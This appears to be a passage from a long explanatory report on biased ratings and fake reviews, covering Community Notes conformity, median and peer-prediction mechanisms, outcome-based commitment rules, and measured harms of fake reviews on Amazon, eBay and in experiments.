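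Over the 12 weeks after the change, the share of minority-side users' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other users. Their total number of ratings did not fall, so they seem to have avoided these notes without leaving the program. Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as strategic conformity, in which minority-side users rate notes as they expect the majority to.

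### What else could explain the changes

The rule applied to everyone, so the study has no control group. At about the same time, X relaxed its definition of "helpful", which raised the number of successful notes on all topics. It also began showing notes to all US users in October 2022, and the midterm elections took place in November. Alimohammadi and colleagues call the comparison between controversial and other topics descriptive and say it doesn't identify the cause.

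New raters could also have changed the minority's share, even if no one changed their behavior. To check this, Alimohammadi and colleagues compared people who had joined before October with those who joined over the next three months. From the autumn to the following year, the minority share fell from 31.4% to 24.8% among the earlier users but stayed near 50% among the newcomers. With a later version of X's algorithm, the minority share among the earlier users fell only from 30.8% to 27.8%.

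They take the difference between the groups as evidence that the earlier users adapted to the rule, but the newcomers faced the same rule and didn't move towards the majority. Each user's viewpoint score is also relative to everyone else's, so an influx of people from the minority side could make earlier users look closer to the majority even if they kept rating the same way.

The fall in the correlation has a similar weakness as evidence of conformity. The study compares ratings with viewpoints that the algorithm estimated from those same ratings. As the program attracted more people and covered more subjects, a single viewpoint scale might have described their ratings less well. That would lower the correlation and raise the prediction error without any conformity.

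The results on controversial topics depend on an imprecise classification. Alimohammadi and colleagues assigned topics in three ways, one based on X's own method and two using language models. The three methods agreed on only 10.9% of the notes that all of them could classify. Still, controversial notes lost ground to other notes under all three methods, and also under a measure based on viewpoint scores instead of topics.

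### How conformity distorts the result

Alimohammadi and colleagues also built a model in which raters lose something by departing from their own opinion and something by departing from the consensus they expect. With squared losses, the best report is

ρ × (own opinion) + (1 − ρ) × (expected consensus),

where ρ is the weight a rater puts on their own opinion. They assume that ρ is lower for more controversial notes. For example, if a rater thinks a note deserves 0.2 but expects a consensus of 0.8, she reports 0.35 when ρ is 0.75 and 0.5 when ρ is 0.5.

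Adding more raters doesn't remove this distortion. If honest ratings would average 0.5, every rater expects an average of 0.8, and ρ is 0.5, the reports average 0.65 however many raters there are. If raters predicted the honest average correctly, their reports would have that same average but would still hide how much they disagreed.

Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that X's algorithm would recover each note's true helpfulness as the numbers of users and notes grew, if raters were honest. If raters conform, the estimate stays wrong for at least one note. The algorithm also underestimates the size of the minority because it places some people with mild minority views on the majority side.

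### Rewarding consistency instead of agreement

Their alternative gives more weight to raters whose behavior is predictable, whether or not they agree with the majority. The platform first fits X's model to all the ratings and calculates each rating's residual, the part the model can't explain. It then weights each rater by one divided by the variance of their residuals and fits the model again. A rater whose residuals have half the standard deviation of another's gets four times the weight. People who consistently disagree with the majority can keep their influence because the model accounts for their viewpoint before the platform calculates the residuals.

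In tests on Community Notes data from July 2023 to June 2024, this method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. The tests did not measure whether the notes it favoured were more accurate.

Consistency can also give a biased reporter more influence than an honest one. Suppose the hotel site uses this method without the viewpoint term. Most reviewers are honest and right 80% of the time, but a few always write "high". An honest reviewer's residuals have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. For a reviewer who always writes "high", the model's estimate of his leniency accounts for most of his ratings. His residuals reflect only the difference between good hotels, where honest ratings average 0.8, and poor ones, where they average 0.2. Their variance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6², or about 0.076, so he gets about twice the weight of an honest reviewer.

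Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that their weights give the most precise estimates of this kind when, after the model adjusts for leniency and viewpoint, every rater reports a private impression whose errors average zero. A reviewer who writes "high" about everything doesn't meet that condition. Alimohammadi and colleagues leave open how contributors would change their ratings if the platform rewarded consistency.

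## Can a rule make honest reporting worthwhile?

Weights based on past accuracy take time to build. A platform might instead look for a rule under which every reporter does best by telling the truth, even in a first report. Whether such a rule exists depends on what reporters want from the published rating.

### Averages and medians

Suppose five guests rate a hotel from 0 to 10, and each wants the published rating to be as close as possible to their own opinion. Their opinions are 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The next table shows what the guest whose opinion is 3 can achieve if the other four are honest.

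| The guest writes | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 7 |
| 3 (honest) | 6.6 | 7 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 8 |

If the site publishes the average, the guest who thinks the hotel deserves a 3 gets closest to that score by writing 0. The others then have reasons to exaggerate too. The ratings stop changing when the guests whose opinions are 7, 8 and 9 all write 10 and the other two write 0, for an average of 6. The guest who thinks the hotel deserves a 6 has to write 0 to offset the other guests' exaggerations.

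The median removes this incentive. The guest whose opinion is 3 is already below the median, so a lower rating doesn't change it. That guest can move the median only by reporting a number above 7, which moves it further from 3. Similarly, a guest above the median can only lower it, further from their own opinion, and the guest in the middle already has the result they prefer.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives a similar example for people who rate language models' responses. An evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3 can pull the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, while the median stays at 6. The paper adds that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards misreporting. The median avoids this when the options lie on a single scale and each person has one preferred value and likes results less the further they fall from it.

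Other rules also work for such users. The site can add some fixed ratings, fewer than the number of guests, to the guests' ratings and take the median of them all. In the example, adding fixed ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives a median of 6. Averaging also gave 6 after everyone had exaggerated, but now the site learns what each guest really thinks. Suppose guests report only their preferred value. Then every rule has this form if it makes honesty best, treats guests alike and never picks a rating when another would suit some guests better and none worse.

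### When users want the highest rating they can get

Using the median rating doesn't make a hotel's owner report honestly. Suppose the other ratings are 3, 4, 6 and 8, and the owner thinks his hotel deserves a 5. By writing 10, he raises the median from 5 to 6. If he thought it deserved a 7, writing 10 would gain him nothing, because the median would be 6 either way. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) makes this point about elections, where a voter who already rates a candidate above the median can't change the result by exaggerating, while under averaging nearly every exaggeration helps. But the owner never loses by writing 10, so he has no reason to write anything else.

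With many such reporters, the median can do worse than the average. If honest ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and 30% of reviewers always write 10, the average rises from 5 to 6.5 and the median to 7.1. The median does better when honest reviewers mostly agree. If their ratings are spread evenly from 4 to 6, the median rises only to 5.4, while the average again rises to 6.5.

Commitment doesn't solve the problem either if the platform has only one report and no later information. Hao and Duan find that users will be honest only if the two ratings the platform announces in advance are equal. Let x be the rating after a "high" report and y the rating after a "low" one. An upward-biased user who has seen a poor hotel will admit it only if y is at least x. If he has seen a good hotel, he will say so only if x is at least y. He is therefore honest in both cases only if x = y. The same argument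 applies to a downward-biased user, with the inequalities reversed.

The platform therefore doesn't use the report. If all users wanted a high rating, that alone would force the ratings x and y to be equal, so the proof doesn't depend on uncertainty about the direction of bias. Choosing ratings at random wouldn't help, because users would compare the average rating after each report, and randomness would only add error.

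### Committing to ratings that depend on later outcomes

Hao and Duan get around this result by having the platform publish several ratings of the same item. One user reports once, at the start. In each later period, the platform publishes a rating and then observes an actual outcome, such as the quality of someone's stay. It commits in advance to how every rating will depend on the initial report and on the outcomes so far.

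The user cares about the total of all the ratings. If the hotel is poor, an upward-biased user will report "low" only if the expected total is at least as high as it would be after a "high". A downward-biased user will report "low" only if the expected total is no higher than it would be after a "high". For both users to report honestly, the two expected totals must be equal. They must also be equal if the hotel is good.

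These conditions constrain only the expected totals, so individual ratings can still differ. The platform can trust a "high" report at first, then cut the rating sharply if the outcomes look like those of a poor hotel. Someone who falsely praised a poor hotel would face that cut often, while someone who honestly praised a good one would rarely face it.

For example, suppose outcomes at good hotels are normally distributed around 1 and those at poor hotels around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The prior is 0.3 and there are two periods. Hao and Duan's formulas give a first rating of 0.79 after a "high" and −0.91 after a "low". The second rating also depends on the first outcome:

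| First outcome | Second rating after "high" | Second rating after "low" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 0.84 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 0.79 | −0.91 |
| −1 | 0.38 | −0.96 |
| −2 | −2.61 | −0.97 |
| −3 | −24.7 | −0.97 |

If the hotel is poor and the user says so, both ratings average −0.91, for a total of −1.82. If he writes "high", the first rating is 0.79 but the second averages −2.61, so the total is again −1.82. The second rating falls below −1 after about 25% of false "highs" but only 0.4% of honest "highs", so the platform rarely has to carry out the threat when users are honest.

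When the variance is 1, Hao and Duan's equation 31 gives the average loss per period as

D² / [(e^(TD²) − 1) / (T(e^(D²) − 1)) − 1 + 1/(p(1 − p))],

where D is the distance between the two means and T the number of periods. With D = 2 and one period, the loss is 0.84. This is four times the usual 0.21, because the two types of hotel are twice as far apart as in the running example. The loss falls to 0.13 with two periods and 0.004 with three.

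Part of this improvement comes from observing outcomes, which would help even without a user. A platform that ignored the report but updated its estimate after the first outcome would have an average loss of about 0.62 over two periods, so the mechanism reduces the loss from 0.62 to 0.13. This large advantage depends on outcomes that clearly distinguish good hotels from poor ones. If the means were only 1 apart, the mechanism's loss would be 0.178, compared with 0.191 for the platform that ignored the report.

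### What the mechanism requires

Some ratings in the table are far outside the range from −1 to 1, although an estimate of average quality should stay within it. The ratings have no limit because, under normal distributions, an extreme outcome can be any number of times more likely at one type of hotel than at the other. Half of the expected cut after a false "high" comes from outcomes below −3, which occur at about one poor hotel in 44. If every rating had to stay between −1 and 1, the best honest rule for two periods would have a loss of about 0.57, not much lower than the 0.62 from ignoring the user.

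The platform must also commit to sometimes publishing numbers it doesn't believe. Suppose a user writes "high" and the first outcome is −2. If the platform believes that the rule has made users honest, it still thinks the hotel is good, yet it has to publish −2.61. *Evolving influence* (Boleslavsky and Lewis, 2016) studies an advocate who advises a planner through a series of decisions and cares only about advancing a cause. The advocate has no influence unless the planner can commit. If the planner can commit, it can use later results to reduce the advocate's incentive to distort advice.

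Even a perfect commitment only makes the user indifferent between lying and telling the truth. A user who cared slightly more about the first rating than the second would prefer to lie. For example, an owner planning to sell his hotel after the first period would lie and take the 0.79. The calculation also requires the platform to know the two distributions, since an error in either could make lying worthwhile.

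Outcomes must come from a source that biased users can't influence. A hotel site that learned about later stays only from reviews would still depend on reports that biased users can distort. The item's type must also stay the same, because otherwise bad outcomes after a "high" report could come from a change in management and not be evidence of a lie. Hao and Duan leave items whose type changes to future work.

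### Paying reporters for predicting each other

If the platform never observes outcomes, it can compare reporters with one another. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed peer prediction, which pays each reporter according to how well their report predicts another person's report on the same item. The platform uses the first report to calculate the probability of each report the second person might make, then scores those probabilities against the second person's actual report.

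Paying raters to agree can reward lying. In Miller and colleagues' example, half of all products are good. Good products satisfy 85% of raters and poor ones satisfy 45%. A dissatisfied rater should still expect a 54% chance that the next rater is satisfied, because most raters are satisfied overall. If agreement on either answer paid the same, she would claim to be satisfied.

Peer prediction avoids this by scoring the prediction that her report implies. If she reports dissatisfaction, the platform predicts a 0.54 chance that the next rater will be satisfied. If she claims to be satisfied, it predicts 0.71. She believes the chance is 0.54, so honesty gives her the better expected score. This requires a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score to the true probability. One such rule is based on squared error, which is lowest on average when the prediction equals the expected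 value. That is also why the platform's best estimate was the expected quality. Raters don't have to do the calculation, but they have to trust the platform to do it correctly.

For the hotel site, suppose again that 30% of hotels are good and guests judge correctly 80% of the time. A guest should expect the next honest guest to write "high" with probability 0.58 after a good stay and 0.26 after a bad one. Under squared-error scoring, a false report lowers the expected score by (0.58 − 0.26)², or about 0.10.

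The site can adjust the first guest's score by any amount that depends only on the second guest's report, because the first guest can't control that report. With the right adjustment, the score is positive when the two reports match and zero when they differ. A match on "high" has to score 1.39 times as much as a match on "low" because "high" is the less common report.

Peer prediction depends on a correlation between what the two people have seen. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a study of AI tools for economic theory, reports that one of its three methods tried to use peer prediction to get honest grades, but compared each grader with a number constructed to be independent of what that grader had seen. The comparison could not reward honesty, and the method's own reviewer rejected the scheme.

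### How large the payment has to be

So far, the reporters have had no stake in the rating. Miller and colleagues show that if a reporter gains a fixed amount from a particular report, the platform can outweigh that gain by multiplying all its payments by a large enough number. Suppose a biased guest gains $10 from a false report, whether he is biased upward or downward. The next table gives the smallest matching payments that make honesty at least as good as lying, assuming the other guest is honest.

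| Guests' accuracy | Payment for matching on "high" | Payment for matching on "low" | Average payment per honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $14 | $12 | $11 |
| 80% | $36 | $26 | $20 |
| 60% | $319 | $273 | $152 |

When guests often misjudge hotels, one guest's experience is a poor guide to another's, so lying barely reduces the chance that their reports match, and the payments must be very large. The site also has to choose the largest gain from lying that its payments will offset. If they offset only $10, a guest who would gain $50 from a false report will still lie. The site can recover the cost by charging everyone a fixed fee, which doesn't affect honesty, but people might then stop writing reviews.

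A reporter often has less to gain from lying when there are many reporters. *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (2020) considers customers of a web service who each get a refund proportional to the share of customers reporting bad service. Without other payments, each customer does best by reporting bad service even if the service was good. But with a $10 maximum refund and 100 customers, one false report raises each customer's refund by only ten cents.

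At 80% accuracy, covering that stake costs about 20 cents per customer, or $20 in total. If everyone lied, the refunds would cost $1,000. If everyone were honest and 38% reported good service, refunds and matching payments would together cost about $640. The paper proves that, as the number of customers grows, the saving approaches what the platform would save if everyone were honest without being paid. The payments don't help against someone who controls many accounts, since his stake covers the reports from all of them.

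Expected payments guide behavior only if people value each extra dollar equally. Suppose the site replaced its payments with a voucher for anyone who would have earned at least $30 on a review. At 80% accuracy, only a match on "high" pays that much, so every guest who wanted the voucher would write "high". Miller and colleagues suggest using the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) seek a stronger guarantee that honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as every other strategy. They find that no existing method naturally provides this guarantee without strong assumptions, and they design one that does when there are only two possible observations.

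### When biased reporters coordinate

Peer prediction makes honesty an equilibrium, but honesty is a best response only if the other reporters are honest too. Suppose 30% of guests always write "high" because their stake in the rating outweighs the payments. A guest who has no such stake and has had a bad stay should then expect the next report to be "high" with probability 0.48. At the payments for 80% accuracy, she can expect about $17 from writing "high" and $14 from writing "low", so the payments give her a reason to lie. The site could restore honesty by raising the payment for a match on "low" from $26 to $53, but it would need to know the share of biased guests to do so.

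Guests can earn even more by coordinating. If everyone writes "high" about every hotel, each guest gets $36, compared with an average of $20 when everyone is honest. Nobody would gain by being the only honest guest, so this is also an equilibrium, and the site learns nothing. Upward-biased guests also get the inflated ratings they wanted. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists these other equilibria and the need to know the prior as the two main reasons that platforms rarely use peer prediction.

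*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that, when there are two possible observations, a suitable scoring rule can make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium in which reports carry information. With a slight modification, honesty can generally pay more than the uninformative equilibria too. These comparisons include only the rule's payments, so an outside stake could still make a coordinated lie worth more.

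Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison partner at random after all the reports are in, so that people don't know whom to coordinate with. This does nothing to stop a simple convention such as "always write high". They also show how each reporter's payment can come from another reporter, so that payments total zero and reporters can't all make money from a coordinated lie, though the lie can still bring the benefit of a better rating.

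The paper on web-service refunds proves that if some customers always tell the truth, however few, then with large enough payments it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone else to report bad service. The platform doesn't need to know who the honest customers are. It pays more for matching another customer's answer when that answer is rare across many similar questions, so when nearly everyone reports bad service, matching an honest report of good service pays very well. But if honest customers are too rare, the payments needed to prevent this coordinated lying cost more than the platform saves.

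Laboratory evidence suggests that coordination is a problem in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers repeatedly played a simple version of the peer-prediction game. The researchers explained how the payments worked and displayed the possible earnings. These workers told the truth less often than workers who had no incentive to be honest, because the payments encouraged them to coordinate on false reports.

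Occasional inspections would avoid the problem, because an inspector's finding doesn't depend on what other reporters write. Gao et al. (2020), in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compare peer prediction with a simpler rule that sometimes rewards people for agreeing with a trusted evaluation and otherwise pays them regardless of what they report. The simpler rule gives stronger incentives for honesty than a large set of peer-prediction methods, and it needs fewer trusted evaluations.

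In the hotel example, suppose the site inspects one hotel in ten and always learns its true quality. To outweigh a $10 stake at 80% accuracy, it could pay $238 for a correct "high" and $136 for a correct "low" at the hotels it inspects, and nothing elsewhere. Payments would average about $13 per honest report, compared with $20 under peer prediction, but the site would also have to pay for the inspections. A guest with that stake would have no reason to lie even if every other reviewer lied.

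## How large are the effects where they have been measured?

A study of biased reports can measure the share of reports that are biased, what readers believe that share to be, or the loss that results. The share is the hardest to measure. Louis, Markopoulos and colleagues, in *Market Performance and Review System Informativeness*, point out that checking a review requires knowing the reviewer's true experience, which researchers usually can't observe. The wording doesn't reveal much either. The economist Brett Hollenbeck explains in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?* that paid reviewers write to get past Amazon's filter. Platforms have private data that would help, but Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, note that regulators and other outsiders usually can't get it to check platforms' claims.

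### Counting biased reports

Some researchers, including Luca and Zervas in their work on Yelp, treat the reviews that a platform filters out as fake, but a filter misses some fake reviews and removes some honest ones. Suppose a filter removes 16% of all reviews, the figure given earlier for Yelp. If it catches 80% of fake reviews and removes 5% of honest ones, about 15% of all reviews are fake. If it catches only 40% of fake reviews and removes no honest ones, 40% of all reviews are fake.

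Mayzlin and colleagues compared hotels' reviews on Tripadvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only customers who had booked could. Extra praise or criticism on Tripadvisor for hotels whose owners or rivals had the most to gain from it suggests manipulation, even if no individual review can be identified as fake. The comparison shows how much more manipulation occurs when people can post without booking, but not the total share of reviews that are fake, because it misses any faking that is equally common on both sites.

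The most direct method is to watch sellers buy reviews. For *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024), research assistants monitored private Facebook groups and recorded about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting five-star reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. The reviewer buys the product, posts a review that Amazon marks as a verified purchase, and then gets a refund from the seller.

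This identifies the products but not the individual fake reviews, since real customers review these products too. Gandhi and colleagues therefore labelled people as fake reviewers if they had given five stars to more than one product whose seller appeared to be buying reviews. On average, these people wrote 47% of the five-star reviews of products whose sellers were seen buying reviews, compared with 0.6% of the reviews of products with honest sellers. The method would wrongly count a real customer who gave five stars to two suspect products, and would miss someone who had sold only one review.

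These and other published estimates count different things:

| Estimate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | All online reviews, including those that hide a deal with the seller | Consumer groups, cited by Louis and colleagues |
| 42% | Amazon reviews judged "fake or unreliable" in 2020, out of 720 million | Lee, cited by Akesson and colleagues |
| 16% | Restaurant reviews that Yelp filters out | Glazer and colleagues |
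| 47% | Five-star reviews of Amazon products seen buying reviews | Gandhi and colleagues |

The 47% figure has the clearest evidence, but it applies only to products already known to buy reviews. Across the full sample, 19% of products bought reviews. That isn't an estimate for Amazon either, because the researchers built the sample around those products and their close competitors.

The data show that paid praise is more common for poor products. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that 41% of genuine reviewers would give five stars to the average product that buys reviews, compared with 64% for other products. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) found that ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common after sellers stopped buying reviews.

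### What shoppers believe

In July 2023, Gandhi and colleagues asked 401 people online how many of 100 random Amazon products had paid-for fake reviews. The average answer was 31. They then showed each person ten product pages and asked how likely each product was to have them. The average estimate was 42% for products that did and 39% for products that didn't. Seeing the text of reviews didn't help people tell the two groups apart. In a later survey of 100 people, those who opened the reviews gave average estimates of 35.2% and 34.8%, respectively.

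Participants were more suspicious of products with high ratings and paid little attention to the number of reviews. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* describes a high number of reviews as one of the best signs that ratings are credible. The median product with purchased reviews had 77 reviews, compared with 274 for the median close competitor.

Someone who answered x% got x cents if the product had bought reviews and 100 − x cents if it hadn't. This is not a proper scoring rule, because a person who believed the chance was 40% could expect 52 cents for saying so but 60 cents for answering zero. Most people don't seem to have exploited this, since the median answers were 40% and 36%, but the averages are only a rough guide to what people believed.

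Participants also estimated what share of a product's reviews were fake if its seller had bought some, and their average answer was 38%. Gandhi and colleagues call this lower than their own estimate of 47%, but the 47% covers only five-star reviews, while the question was about all reviews. The products that bought reviews had an average rating of 4.34. If every review gave either one or five stars, as the paper's model assumes, about 84% of these products' reviews would have five stars, and 47% of those would be 39% of all reviews. By this rough conversion, the participants' average answer was close to the paper's estimate, although they couldn't tell which sellers had bought reviews.

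### Misinformation and mistrust on Amazon

Gandhi and colleagues used these beliefs, together with Amazon ratings, prices and estimated sales, to simulate the market with and without fake reviews. They separate misinformation, which is the effect of false ratings on shoppers who believe all reviews are honest, from mistrust, which is the effect of shoppers' suspicion. Mistrust lowers shoppers' estimates of all products, whether or not their reviews are fake. The next table, calculated from these simulations, compares each case with a market that has neither effect, after sellers have adjusted their prices.

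| | Shoppers' welfare | Amazon's revenue | Units sold by sellers who buy reviews | Units sold by honest sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation only | −0.79% | +0.69% | +27.6% | −2.6% |
| Mistrust only | +0.15% | −1.74% | −3.0% | −1.5% |
| Both | −0.68% | −0.96% | +25.4% | −4.1% |

Misinformation and mistrust together cost shoppers an average of about $0.15, although the figure in the paper's introduction is $0.24. Almost all of the loss comes from misinformation, which leads people to buy worse products. Mistrust also leads to mistakes, but shoppers usually switch to something only slightly worse. They also benefit from lower prices, because sellers who can't stand out through their ratings have to compete on price.

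In the revised paper, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) conclude that price competition offsets most of the harm that mistrust does to shoppers, which suggests a small loss for shoppers instead of the small gain in the 2024 draft. They also conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. The text of the 2024 draft reported a slight rise in Amazon's revenue, but the draft's simulations showed the 0.96% fall in the table. UCLA Anderson Review gives newer sales effects of +27.2% for sellers who buy reviews and −4.4% for honest ones.

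Even if fake reviews cost Amazon money, it has little reason to remove them quietly. If it deleted every fake review and shoppers remained as suspicious as before, the market would move from the last row of the table to the middle one. Amazon's revenue would fall by about 0.8% and shoppers' welfare would rise by about 0.8%, which is the worst outcome in the table for Amazon and the best for shoppers. Removing the fakes and restoring trust would raise revenue by 1.0%. Persuading shoppers that all reviews were honest, without removing any, would raise it by 1.7%, though Gandhi and colleagues doubt this could last once shoppers noticed that products didn't match their ratings.

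Sellers have a clearer incentive to bias reviews. A fake review costs a seller roughly the cost of making the product plus 25% of its price for taxes, fees and Amazon's commission. Most sellers who buy reviews would earn this back within a few quarters, but only about half of honest sellers would do so within two years if they bought reviews. Posting fake negative reviews of a rival is less profitable because the seller pays full price for the rival's product, and some of the customers who leave the rival go elsewhere. Purchased reviews on Amazon are therefore likely to bias ratings mostly upward.

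These calculations leave out moral qualms, which may explain why some honest sellers who could profit from fake reviews don't buy them. They also leave out the risk of punishment. In October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission banned buying and selling fake reviews, with penalties of up to nearly $52,000 per violation.

The theory of exaggeration predicts that more sellers would start buying reviews if shoppers became more trusting. The simulations can't show how many more, because they take as given which sellers buy reviews.

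### An experiment with 10,000 shoppers

Akesson and colleagues measured the loss by controlling which reviews people saw. On a mock Amazon site, participants chose one of five dash-cams, five headphones or five cordless vacuum cleaners, and some received the product they chose. The consumer organization Which? had rated one of the five a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", but participants didn't see these labels. In five of the six groups, the worst product had a false rating of 4.8 stars, about 1.4 stars above its real one.

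| What participants saw | Chose the worst product | Chose a middling product | Chose the best product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fake reviews | 10.5% | 61.2% | 28.3% |
| False star rating | 16.3% | 57.1% | 26.7% |
| False stars and fake written reviews | 23.1% | 53.8% | 23.1% |
| False stars and obviously fake written reviews | 21.5% | 54.5% | 24.0% |
| False stars, fake written reviews and a platform endorsement | 24.8% | 50.6% | 24.7% |
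| The same, with a warning | 18.9% | 57.1% | 23.9% |

The obviously fake reviews included some about face cream and others whose writers admitted that the seller had offered them a reward. A careful reader would have discounted these, yet they drew almost as many people to the worst product as the more plausible fake reviews did. This may be partly because fewer people read them. Participants who saw the obviously fake reviews were 3.8 percentage points less likely to say they had read the reviews than participants who saw no fake ones.

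To put a value on these mistakes, Akesson and colleagues gave another 1,000 people full information about the products and asked what they would pay. For headphones, the average was £26 for the best pair and £6 for the worst. False stars and fake written reviews together reduced the value of what participants chose by about £7, or 12 cents for each dollar spent. The loss was 8 cents for people who said they didn't trust reviews and 13 cents for those who did. Frequent Amazon users were more affected than others and took about 30 seconds less to complete the task.

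The warning was a banner stating that some reviews might be fake, with advice on spotting them. It cut the share of people who chose the worst product by nearly six percentage points, but those people switched to middling products rather than the best one. Akesson and colleagues estimate that the warning removed 44% of the harm, but this figure is imprecise because the 95% interval for the gain of about £3 per person runs from just below zero to about £6. The fake reviews stayed the same when the warning appeared, whereas in Knapp's model fake reviewers respond to greater awareness by writing more moderate reviews.

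The loss of 12 cents per dollar in the experiment is about 20 times the loss of 0.6 cents per dollar of sales in the Amazon simulations. The experiment shows how much harm fake reviews can do to a shopper who sees them in an unfavourable setting, while the simulations estimate the average harm across many purchases. Everyone in the experiment's five treatment groups saw false praise for the worst of five products and had to choose one of the five, at prices that couldn't change. False stars and fake written reviews moved almost 13% of participants to the worst product. In the simulations, fake reviews raised the market share of the sellers who bought them by only about three percentage points, from 12.9% to 16.2% of units sold.

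### Why eBay's ratings can still be informative

Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, calibrated a model to eBay data. They found that once a seller had completed 25 transactions and received about 17 ratings, a buyer could correctly classify the seller as high or low quality 95% of the time. The error that remains after learning is therefore small, at 5%, even though eBay's ratings are biased.

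Hui and colleagues assume that buyers who leave a rating tell the truth, but that unhappy buyers are much less likely to leave one, so the bias comes from missing ratings. They asked 1,000 US online shoppers about eBay sellers. On average, the shoppers thought that 69% of new sellers were high-quality, and that a buyer would have a good experience 88% of the time with a high-quality seller and 49% of the time with a low-quality one. In the calibrated model, buyers rate at least 74% of good experiences but may rate as few as 7% of bad ones. They are more likely to leave a rating if the transaction changed their opinion of the seller.

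At those minimum rates, about 99% of a high-quality seller's ratings and 91% of a low-quality seller's would be positive. Buyers would leave 34% of a high-quality seller's transactions unrated, compared with 60% of a low-quality seller's, so missing ratings distinguish the two better. After 25 transactions, a buyer who considered both ratings and missing ratings would classify about 94% of sellers correctly, compared with about 85% for a buyer who looked only at the ratings and 69% for one who assumed that every seller was of high quality. Hui and colleagues assume that buyers see the whole record, including unrated transactions, and know how to interpret it, which may not be true of real shoppers.

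This result is compatible with the harm on Amazon because the two kinds of bias differ. On eBay, unhappy buyers are reluctant to rate any seller, so a reader who knows the pattern can correct for it. On Amazon, some products have bought much of their praise and others none, and shoppers can't tell which. Suppose 80% of a product's reviews are positive. If all the reviews are honest, 80% of customers were satisfied, but if 40% are purchased praise, only 67% were. More reviews wouldn't show which case applies. Manipulation is also costly on eBay because each rating requires a transaction, though sellers on Amazon have found they can afford to refund the buyer.

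Biased ratings can also affect how sellers behave. Buyers on eBay had reason to withhold negative ratings for fear that sellers would retaliate in kind, until eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers negatively. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, found that reducing this strategic bias significantly raised buyers' satisfaction but didn't cause more sellers to leave. This suggests that existing sellers improved their service.

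A single false rating can influence later ones. Hui and colleagues studied negative ratings that buyers left by mistake and later withdrew. After such a rating, sellers with a long record received about 4.5 negative or neutral ratings for every 100 positive ones, up from about 3.

### When trust does not return

In a laboratory, researchers can fix the share of false reviews and measure what traders lose because of it. Louis and colleagues had 144 participants trade in markets of three buyers and three sellers for 90 rounds. Each seller chose a price and either high quality, which cost 3 points and was worth 12 to a buyer, or low quality, which cost nothing and was worth nothing. Buyers saw the prices and a positive or negative review of each seller's previous round. They could also take a safe alternative worth 2 points.

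A computer generated the reviews, and participants knew how often it made errors. In markets with accurate reviews, 93% of reviews were right. In markets with false praise, low-quality sellers got a positive review 65% of the time, and in markets with false criticism, high-quality sellers got a negative review 65% of the time. Where both kinds of error were common, only 60% of reviews were right. After 45 rounds, every market switched to accurate reviews, and participants learned the new error rates.

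| Reviews in the first half | Gains from trade, first half | Gains from trade, second half | Buyers who bought, first half | Buyers who bought, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 63% | 64% | 83% | 81% |
| False praise | 41% | 40% | 65% | 46% |
| False criticism | 39% | 62% | 61% | 79% |
| Both | 38% | 67% | 54% | 76% |

Gains are a percentage of the most the traders could have achieved. All three kinds of false reviews reduced gains by more than a third. Once reviews became accurate, trade recovered in every condition except the one with false praise. Sellers there chose high quality 77% of the time in the second half, much as in the other markets, but buyers stayed away. They would have done better to buy, since purchases in those markets earned them about 4 points on average, twice as much as the safe alternative. Each condition had only six markets, so the size of this lasting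 effect is uncertain.

Mistrust did far more damage in the laboratory than in the Amazon simulations. In the simulations, suspicious shoppers mostly moved to similar products, and sellers cut prices to keep them. In the laboratory, buyers who distrusted the sellers left the market, and sellers could not cut prices much to win them back, because the average price was already below 7 points and the rules set a minimum of 6.
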